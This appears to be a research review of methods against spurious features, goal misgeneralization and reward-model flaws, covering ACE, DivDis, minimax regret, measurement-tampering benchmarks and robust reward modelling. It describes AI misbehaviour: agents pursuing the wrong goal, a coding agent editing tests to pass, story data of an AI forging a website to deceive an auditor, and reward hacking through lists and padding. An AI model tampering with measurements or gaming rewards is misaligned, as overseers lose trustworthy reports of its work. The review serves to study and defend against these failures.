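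Two details of the set-up favour ACE. First, the score averages accuracy on the intended and spurious features. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the DivDis heads were more accurate on the intended feature, so the average understates the value of DivDis to someone who wants only the intended rule. Second, the main results use the better of two versions of ACE for each dataset. The version described above selects equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement and worked better on the three balanced datasets. The other selects the most probable disagreements of either kind and worked better on the three unbalanced ones. The difference was large, and a developer would need some idea of the balance in the new data to make the same choice.

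### A training set with exceptions

Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the unmodified Waterbirds dataset, where 5% of the training birds stand on the wrong background. Both heads had to fit the bird labels. The researchers again used labelled test data to choose which head to score on which feature.

| Method | Bird, average | Background, average | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
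| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 90.7 ± 1.1% | 70.9 ± 2.3% |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 72.9 ± 1.3% | 67.7 ± 8.1% |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 74.0 ± 3.6% | 53.9 ± 12.8% |
| ERM | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 63.1 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% | 33.1 ± 23.4% |

ACE's lead of 3.2 points over DivDis in the worst group is well within the spread of the DivDis runs. Its clear advantage is that its second head learned the background much better. With a lower bound of 0.1, ACE was no better than ERM in the worst group, allowing for the spread.

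Other researchers got higher figures on this dataset. Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of at least 81% for DivDis, and Pagliardini and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 88.7% for D-BAT. Daniels and colleagues tuned every method without labels from the new data, which may explain part of the difference. All these worst-group figures are below the roughly 91% that group DRO reaches with group labels.

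D-BAT improved most when the first head received background labels and only the second had to learn to classify the bird. Its worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3%, probably because the second head had a clean background rule to disagree with. ACE with a lower bound of 0.5 rose to 75.6%, and DivDis stayed at about 67%.

### Choosing the lower bound

A developer who doesn't know the mix rate can try to infer it from the loss on held-out data. If the lower bound is below the true rate, the heads can disagree confidently on all the selected inputs, and the held-out loss stays low. Once the bound exceeds the true rate, the loss should rise. Daniels and colleagues ran ACE with many bounds and looked for the highest one that kept the held-out loss low. The signal was very strong on the stacked images and moderate on Waterbirds and CelebA.

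However, they chose the cut-off for "low" ad hoc, already knowing the true mix rate and the test results, so nobody yet knows whether it works on other datasets. The procedure also takes many training runs. For early stopping at a fixed bound, the held-out loss was much more reliable and correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy. It needs no labels from the new data, whereas IRM on Colored MNIST needed such labels to find good settings.

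### What the heads find to disagree about

Even with the right mix rate, the heads may disagree about something irrelevant. Suppose the new photographs come from a different camera. A head could rely on the background in the old camera's pictures and the brightness of the sky in the new camera's. That head would fit every training label and still satisfy the disagreement loss. Daniels and colleagues list this problem and sensitivity to the lower bound as ACE's two basic limitations. Pagliardini and colleagues describe the same weakness in D-BAT, which fails when telling old data from new is easier than learning another useful feature. Penalizing networks for representing the old and new inputs differently might help, but Daniels and colleagues leave this to future work.

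Benoit and colleagues found evidence that heads learn rules that suit the network but mean nothing to people. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two sets of five, and added a spurious rule that was completely correlated with this division in training. To measure how well a rule suits a network, they labelled images by the rule, trained two new networks on them from different starting points, and counted how often the two agreed on unseen images. Agreement was 83% for the intended rule, 82% for the rules D-BAT found, 81% for the rules DivDis found, and 63% for random answers on the new images. Yet the D-BAT and DivDis rules were right only 60.1% and 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

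On Waterbirds, pretraining raised D-BAT's worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% and raised that of DivDis by even more. The kind of pretraining also matters. In tests on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of household items, and on Waterbirds with complete correlation, replacing the best combination of network and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no combination was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy predicted these results poorly, since the model that ranked first on ImageNet did badly in every case.

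The right network even depends on the unlabelled data. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Benoit and colleagues used two spurious rules, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that suits ResNet18, a standard image network. Both rules matched the intended one on every training image. D-BAT's results depended on which spurious rule always disagreed with the intended rule in the new data, while the other agreed with it half the time:

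| Rule that is always wrong in the new data | Simple network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The simple network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT succeeds when its first model learns a rule that the new data always contradict. A developer who doesn't know the spurious rule can't tell in advance which network will learn such a rule.

### More hypotheses, or better unlabelled data

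Training more hypotheses to improve coverage helped D-BAT no more than it helped DivDis. On Waterbirds with complete correlation, using the second-best network, D-BAT's best model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether Benoit and colleagues trained two, three, four or five models. This may be partly because, when two models already give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a third has to agree with one of them.

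The number of models is also a poor measure of coverage. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead lists the ten most important concepts for each model and counts the distinct concepts across the lists. This works for models that predict named concepts and then base their answers on them. A high count means that the models use varied information, but possibly none of them combines it in the intended way.

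In *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), more unlabelled data helped in one of two cases. With as many unlabelled images as training images, about 39% of the models trained on photographs of faces stopped relying on ethnicity, the spurious feature, compared with 1% to 20% before the increase. On artificial shapes, 10% to 15% stopped relying on colour, a marginal improvement.

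Unlabelled images with unusual combinations of features may be hard to collect, so several groups have tried substitutes. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) generates such images with a diffusion model and trains 100 networks to disagree about them. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) uses the hardest training examples instead. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) uses blurred training images, with the aim of recognizing unfamiliar inputs. If animal and background were completely correlated in the training data, neither hard examples nor blurred ones would separate the two, since a blurred cow still stands on grass. A generative model can put the cow on sand if it has learned to vary the animal and the background separately.

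## Do these methods work on agents' goals and on tampered measurements?

An agent whose training rewards fit two goals can learn the wrong one and pursue it skilfully. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left of a computer-generated level, dodges obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. The agent therefore earns the same reward whether its goal is to get the coin or to go right.

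In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so its success rate means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested an ordinarily trained agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the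 same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests it had been hitting the coin by accident.

The coin always lay next to a wall in training, so the goal "go to the wall" also fitted the rewards. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. But the estimates from the agent's critic, the component that predicts how much reward is still to come, were highest for positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A single training run had therefore produced different spurious goals in two parts of the same system.

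Low reward alone doesn't show that an agent has a wrong goal, since it may just be incompetent. Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases by comparing two probabilities for the agent's sequence of moves τ:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

One test for goal misgeneralization compares two probabilities of an agent's trajectory τ. The first is its average probability over agents that pursue various possible goals, and the second is its average over policies that pursue none. If the agent earns little reward and the first probability is higher than the second, the behavior counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the negative logarithms of the two probabilities were 14.1 and 30 for an agent that walked to the goal's old location, so the first probability was much higher. For an agent that got lost, they were 72 and 69, so the second was higher. The calculation quickly becomes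 intractable in larger environments.

### Adding a few exceptions

In CoinRun, limited variation in the coin's position during training was enough to correct the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failures by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues placed it randomly within the rightmost fifth of every level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere, including in positions it hadn't seen in training.

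Training away the wrong goal was harder in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

### Two reward functions from unlabelled levels

Adding exceptions requires a developer who can supply the correct reward in them. Armstrong and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn the intended goal without any rewards in the new levels. They used ACE, the method that trains hypotheses to disagree on selected new inputs, to learn reward functions instead of classifiers:

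1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, which supply examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations. Each example consists of two successive images and the agent's action.
2. It explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and records the first 50 time steps of each. It receives no reward.
3. ACE produces two reward functions that fit the old examples but differ on the new ones. In this experiment, one rewarded reaching the right end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
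4. A person looks at two images, one that scores highly under each function, and picks the one that shows success.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent that doesn't use the person's choice, which is a single bit of information. It instead maximizes the average of the two functions, (R_right + R_coin)/2. If each goal is worth 1, achieving both scores 1 and achieving only one scores 0.5, so the agent tries to achieve both. When it can achieve only one, the coin is worth no more than the other goal, so it should pursue whichever is easier to reach.

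| Agent | Information about the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | None | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 50 levels without rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | 50 levels without rewards, and one human choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent's behaviour also changed as expected. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent turned back for it while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

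With 50,000 test levels, chance differences between levels can't explain these gaps. But Armstrong and colleagues give only one figure for each agent, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs. They also give no figure for an agent trained with the true reward on randomly placed coins, so we can't tell how close 71.70% is to the best possible score.

Averaging can also favor harmful actions, despite being described as "prudent". It works in CoinRun because pursuing either goal does no harm under the other hypothesis. But suppose an action is worth 1 under one reward function and −0.5 under the other. Its average is 0.25, so an agent that maximizes the average would prefer it to doing nothing, even though the action is harmful if the second reward function is correct.

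Two of the paper's authors, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, founded Aligned AI, the company that owns and markets ACE, so they had a commercial interest in the result. The company's publicity claimed more than the paper did. A press release describes an AI that works out to go for the coin without new reward information, "just as a human would", and doesn't mention that a person chose between the possible goals. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, reports that ACE itself tests which goal better accounts for the new data. In the paper, a person made that choice for the best-scoring agent, and levels without rewards could not have settled it. Armstrong also told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half of the 50 examples. The paper uses 50 levels and contains no experiment with fewer.

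### Training on the levels with the most regret

If rewards are available in the new situations, a developer can instead search for the levels in which a wrong goal does the most damage. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study this approach, which is the counterpart of group DRO for agents. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward that π can expect:

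G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

V is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst mixture of levels Λ:

min_π max_Λ E_{θ∼Λ}[G(π; θ)].

Here, levels replace groups and regret replaces loss. The search should pick the worst levels by high regret rather than low reward, because a search for low reward could settle on a maze in which walls cut off the cheese. No policy can earn reward in that maze, so the agent would learn nothing from it. Its regret is zero, so a search for high regret would not select it.

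Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so rare exceptions have little effect on training. Suppose the cheese lies in the corner in 99 of every 100 training mazes, and finding it is worth 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99, while an ideal mouse averages 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could produce either. But the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in any maze where it misses the cheese, so minimax training would keep selecting such mazes.

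A similar failure can occur even when the exceptions are part of every training run. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where apples give reward, monsters take it away, and shields protect against monsters. In short training episodes, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields usually made sense. In longer test episodes, after the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on longer episodes didn't have this problem.

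Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalize the argument in two theorems. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that pursues the spurious goal perfectly can fall more than C short of the best possible reward there. In all other levels, such a policy earns the best possible reward. Total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β their larger share in deployment, and ε how far short of its optimum training stops.

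- If α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the best average training reward pursues the spurious goal perfectly in use and falls more than βC short of the best possible reward.
- Every policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is within ε of the best possible reward in use, whatever the mixture of levels.

The second result follows almost directly from the definition. The theorem assumes that the policy can see the whole level, so an ideal policy has no regret on any level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. If the agent sees only part of each level, the bound must also allow for regret that no policy could avoid. The first theorem shows only that ordinary training may accept a policy with the wrong goal, not that it will find one.

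### Results in the mazes

In practice, an algorithm has to find the high-regret levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such algorithms. The simpler one stores randomly generated levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high, and trains the agent on them repeatedly. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so both algorithms depended on a few distinguishing levels being generated by chance.

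In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods led to the right goal when 1% were, and some did with fewer. In a second maze, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the spurious goal was to reach the dish. Ordinary training was reliable there with 1% distinguishing levels, and regret-based training worked with fewer.

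In the third task, the mouse earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wasted time. When the best achievable reward was calculated exactly, ACCEL learned the right goal on all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. That calculation is rarely possible outside small mazes, and the practical alternative is to use the highest reward the agent has ever earned on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on the third task.

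The likely reason is that an agent rarely gets a high score by chance when chests are scarce. The estimate of the best achievable reward is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too low, so the search skips the levels that the agent needs.

With no distinguishing levels, the algorithms have nothing to amplify, just as group DRO has nothing to reweight under complete correlation. But a variant of ACCEL whose changes could create distinguishing levels avoided the wrong goal even then. Being able to create these missing levels is an advantage of working in a simulator. The developer doesn't need to know the spurious goal in advance, but the reward must be correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, and a search for high regret could then repeatedly train the agent on the mistakes.

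### When the measurements are wrong

Developers often can't directly observe whether an agent succeeded, so they reward it according to measurements. The agent might then tamper with the measurements. A coding agent, for example, might change its program's tests so that they pass. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying this problem. Each has a trusted set, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, in which some are faked and the developer doesn't know which. The task is to tell real successes from fake ones among cases where every measurement is positive.

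In the trusted set, "the outcome was good" and "all the measurements are positive" agree on every example, so the two are completely correlated. The untrusted set serves as the unlabelled new data.

One dataset, Diamond in a Vault, consists of short computer programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, while other lines of code make the vault report the right shine and description. Another dataset, Generated Stories, contains stories about an AI with a profit target. In some, the AI plans to deceive an auditor, for instance with a forged bank website. GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged what the auditor would find and whether the AI really made the money.

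Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on these two datasets. They trained two heads to fit the trusted set and to disagree on the untrusted set, without using the untrusted set's measurements as labels. ACE normally looks for disagreements in both directions, but here it looked only for cases in which the measurement head predicts "positive" and the outcome head predicts "bad". The researchers knew that a good outcome produces positive measurements, so the opposite disagreement should not occur.

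This prior knowledge also determines which head to use. The outcome is bad wherever the hypotheses disagree, so the intended head is the one that predicts "bad" in those cases. Nobody has to label them, whereas in CoinRun a person had to choose between the coin and the right-hand end of the level.

The researchers scored each method by its AUC for telling real successes from fake ones. The best method reached 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories, averaged over eight runs. ACE came within 1% of the best method on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, ACE scored lower than the best method but substantially higher than the two baselines, one trained only on the trusted set and the other to predict all the measurements. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on Generated Stories.

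The best method relies on traces of failed tampering. It trains a simple classifier to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted cases in which the measurements contradict one another, then uses the classifier to detect successful tampering too. It would lose its training examples if an agent never left such contradictions. ACE's main advantage here is that it doesn't need them. However, Daniels and colleagues don't make clear whether ACE started from a model that had already learned to predict the untrusted measurements. If it did, ACE used those measurements indirectly.

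Other features of the test made it easier than detecting real tampering would be. ACE's lower bound on disagreement was 0.1, which roughly matched the share of untrusted cases that were fake successes (about 10%). A developer wouldn't normally know that share. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the data by hand or had GPT-4 invent it, rather than training an agent that learned to tamper. They consider the diamond dataset their least realistic. In their most realistic one, the task is to tell whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests, and none of their techniques improved much on simple baselines there. Daniels and colleagues did not test ACE on that dataset.

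On the diamond task, a head that detects tampering can score as well as one that detects the diamond, because Roger and colleagues left out of the test set any case in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. A high score therefore doesn't show which of the two a head has learned. Either head would help a developer who wants to stop rewarding tampering, but they would disagree when someone had tampered with the measurements and the diamond was still in the vault.

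## Can they make a reward model track quality instead of its correlates?

In CoinRun, the reward comes from the game, whereas a language-model assistant usually gets its reward from a reward model. For a request x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the usual loss for training the reward model is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss. It is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the preferred answer scores two points lower.

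The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a reward model can reduce it by rewarding anything that preferred answers tend to have more of. If raters like thorough answers, and thorough answers are usually longer, a reward model that counts words will get most comparisons right. Similarly, it can reward formatting instead of careful organization, or agreement with the user instead of an understanding of the question.

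A small bias in a reward model can have a large effect once an assistant is trained to maximize its scores. Suppose the reward model adds 0.1 to an answer's score for every 50 extra words and 0.5 for correcting a factual error. The length bonus hardly affects the comparison between two answers of similar length, but the assistant can gain as much from 250 words of padding as from correcting the error.

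### Equal accuracy, different scores

Reward models are underspecified in the same way as the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues studied. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons, again varying only the seed. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 models of the largest size chose the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

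The models diverged when the researchers used them to select answers. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 16 answers to choose from, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different ones more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining seed overrated each other's choices, and larger models had the same problem. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarizer by reinforcement learning against one reward model, the reward models agreed even less about its new summaries.

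### Averages and worst cases

One remedy is to combine several reward models. The simplest combination is the average score, and the most cautious is the lowest score. In this made-up example, five reward models score one sound answer and three bad ones:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
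| Bad answer that four models overrate | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 |

Averaging the five models' scores corrects an error that only one of them makes. Taking the lowest score also corrects an error that four models share, but then a good answer gets a low score if even one model underrates it. Neither method helps when all five models make the same error.

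Scores from different models need a common zero before they can be combined this way. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to the same request leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so the lowest score might come from whichever model has the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

In their experiments, averaging the reward models' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score worked worse overall. They used best-of-n selection to pick summaries and had a larger reward model compare these with the original summarizer's output. Summaries picked by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Those picked by averaging five models won 87.3% of the time when the models shared a pretraining seed and 90% when their pretraining seeds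 differed. The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model used as a judge found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the answers worse.

Ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about half of the helpful assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the training comparisons. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models favored them without any obvious basis in the raters' choices. In another task, summaries became twice as long, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.

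Another approach is to let the assistant change less where reward models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) illustrates this with three possible answers, the worst of which has the least reliable score. In simulations, ordinary optimization had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking an answer at random, compared with 0.15% for the paper's method. However, the paper assumes that each score is right on average and that errors on different answers are independent. If all the reward models overrate answers with lists, both assumptions are false.

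### What the comparisons must contain

Combining models can't supply information that is missing from the comparisons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask what would allow a reward model to predict how a person's preference would change if one property of an answer changed. They give a set of conditions that are together sufficient:

- **Consistency.** The recorded label is the person's actual preference between the two answers shown.
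- **No hidden confounding.** Nothing unrecorded about the raters influences both which answers they see and which they prefer. Medical experts might violate this by asking technical questions and also preferring technical answers.
- **Latent sufficiency.** Some set of features of the request and answer captures everything that affects the person's judgement.
- **Latent positivity.** Every combination of those features can occur in the data. Complete correlation violates this condition.

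Strong correlations cause problems even when they are imperfect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used answers rated separately for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated artificial preferences that weighted truthfulness at 1/4 and instruction-following at 3/4, then varied how strongly the two ratings correlated in training. The reward models saw only the text and the preferences.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
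|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on data like the training data barely reveals the problem. The correlation is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, which developers often use to train reward models. Both features in this experiment are real qualities, so the difficulty isn't limited to superficial cues such as length.

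### Worst-group training on preferences

Group DRO, which trains on whichever group has the highest loss, carries over to comparisons easily. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply it to groups of people. They build on direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. The assistant's own probabilities supply the score:

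r_π(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant gives answer y to request x, π₀ is the same probability before this stage of training, and β is a constant. The robust version minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss of the worst group:

min_π max_g E_g[ −log σ( r_π(x, y⁺) − r_π(x, y⁻) ) ].

The request x also identifies the group, so the assistant can learn different answers for different groups. As in group DRO, each group's weight grows with its loss.

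Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant with a squared loss on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred answer was the most popular one in each country, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-performing country and narrowed the gap between countries. In simulations, it also helped when groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, where weighting groups by size does nothing. The researchers expect little benefit when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

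This protects minorities from an assistant that fits only the majority, but it doesn't separate quality from length. If raters in all five countries favoured long answers, a reward model could reduce its loss in every group by counting words. To target length, a developer could instead make a separate group for comparisons in which the shorter answer won. That is easy because a program can count words, but grouping comparisons by agreement with the user would require somebody to judge each pair of answers.

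### Pairs that differ in one quality

IRM, which looks for patterns that hold across environments, depends on the data happening to vary in the right way. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, create the variation themselves. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as accuracy and relevance.
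2. It rewrites existing answers to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version gets the label "preferred".
3. The developer also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the developer keeps those it gets wrong or is unsure about. A new reward model trains on these together with the original comparisons.

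Suppose one answer about ibuprofen has 300 words and another has 100. As replies to a question about baking bread, both are useless, so the longer one should not score higher. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ].

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Unlike group DRO, this method doesn't require a list of the spurious features.

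Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. These are the accuracies on RewardBench for Bradley–Terry reward models built on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| Method | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
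| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from the safety questions, and Crome does worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. Crome's overall lead is larger (87.8% against 82.5%) with a second type of reward model, which compares two answers directly.

A second benchmark, reWordBench, changes the wording or adds irrelevant material without changing the meaning. Crome's direct-comparison model beat the others on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy still fell 19.8% from its RewardBench level, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so it remained sensitive to superficial changes. The benchmark doesn't test whether a reward model favours answers that agree with a mistaken user.

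A reward model could satisfy the ties on unrelated questions and still reward length in relevant answers. For example, it could compute relevance × (quality + length), which gives zero to both ibuprofen answers under the bread question. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between relevant answers, rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. These ties gave the best results on reWordBench, while the unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. The fact that ties on unrelated questions still allow a reward for length may explain part of that difference.

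### Separating the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove spurious features inside the reward model without creating new comparisons. Their method, CausalRM, encodes a language model's internal representation of the request and answer in two parts, a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Training then does four things:

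- It computes the reward from the causal part alone, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
- It penalizes the amount of information in each part.
- It trains an adversary, a small extra layer that predicts the preferred answer from the non-causal part, and changes the encoding so that the adversary's predictions get worse.
- It requires the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation, so that information left out of the causal part has to go into the other.

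CausalRM was 72.3% accurate on held-out pairs from the dialogue data used for training, compared with 70.6% for an ordinary reward model. On four other dialogue datasets, average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 62.3%. The effect was larger after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Assistants trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% of problems correctly on the two main test sets, compared with 67.8% for those trained with an ordinary reward model and 72.5% for those trained with the best competing method.

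Yang and colleagues also tested two spurious features directly. To test the first, they grouped preferred mathematics answers by length. CausalRM's average reward hardly changed between groups, while the other reward models tended to score longer answers lower.

The second test was meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training, so the phrase predicted which answer was preferred. In the test data, 30% of each kind had the phrase, so it no longer did. Compared with training on unaltered data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model and 1.7 for CausalRM. This shows that CausalRM is better at resisting a planted phrase, which is a much simpler feature than agreement with a user's mistaken opinion.

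It is not obvious why the method should ignore the phrase, since nothing in its objective marks the phrase as spurious. Because the phrase predicts the raters' choices, the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal part, and the Bradley–Terry loss favours including it in the causal part. The information penalty may explain much of the result, since InfoRM, an earlier method with such a penalty but no separate non-causal part, lost only 4.0 points. But such a penalty could just as well favour a simple spurious feature over a complicated intended one.

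Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a limit to a similar adversarial method. In their experiment, some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and each group mostly saw its own kind of request. The adversary improved predictions for raters who saw the other kind, but only if the training data contained some of these cases. When it contained none, accuracy on them was below 55% with or without the adversary.

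### Reward models that disagree as people do

DivDis makes hypotheses differ by penalizing similar answers on new data. With preferences, the differences can come from the raters instead. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of reward models whose votes match the raters' votes. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, then reward models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. The error for one comparison is

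(p̂ − p)²,

where p̂ is the weighted share of reward models that favour A and p is the share of raters who do. A single reward model has to rank one answer first, so its error here is at least (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can bring it to zero.

Halpern and colleagues build the set by training one reward model on the vote shares, training the next on the remaining error, and readjusting all the weights after each addition. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to achieve a lower error than any single model could. Each reward model would be used to train a separate assistant representing one viewpoint, and a user could choose among the assistants.

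Vote shares do not show which preferences belong together. Suppose half of the raters prefer the formal answer to one question and half prefer the short answer to another. The shares would be the same whether these were the same people or entirely different people. The method may therefore produce a combination of preferences that no actual rater holds. Also, if all the raters favour longer answers, there is no disagreement to represent, so nothing in the method would lead to a model that ignores length.

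HyRe chooses among hypotheses by reweighting a reward model's heads. On RewardBench, the best possible weights would have given 93.1% accuracy, 3.4 points more than HyRe reached with ten labelled comparisons from each kind of task. So the heads contained useful alternatives that HyRe didn't fully identify from those labels.

Harmlessness was harder. Lee and colleagues started from heads trained on general preferences. The plain average of these heads scored 50.9% on harmlessness comparisons, about the same as guessing. Reweighting the heads raised this to 57.7%, while fine-tuning the whole model on harmlessness data reached 73.3%. But fine-tuning reduced accuracy on helpfulness to 32.1%, compared with 64.2% after reweighting.

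Because HyRe's heads share one pretrained network, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they will also share many errors, which reweighting cannot correct.

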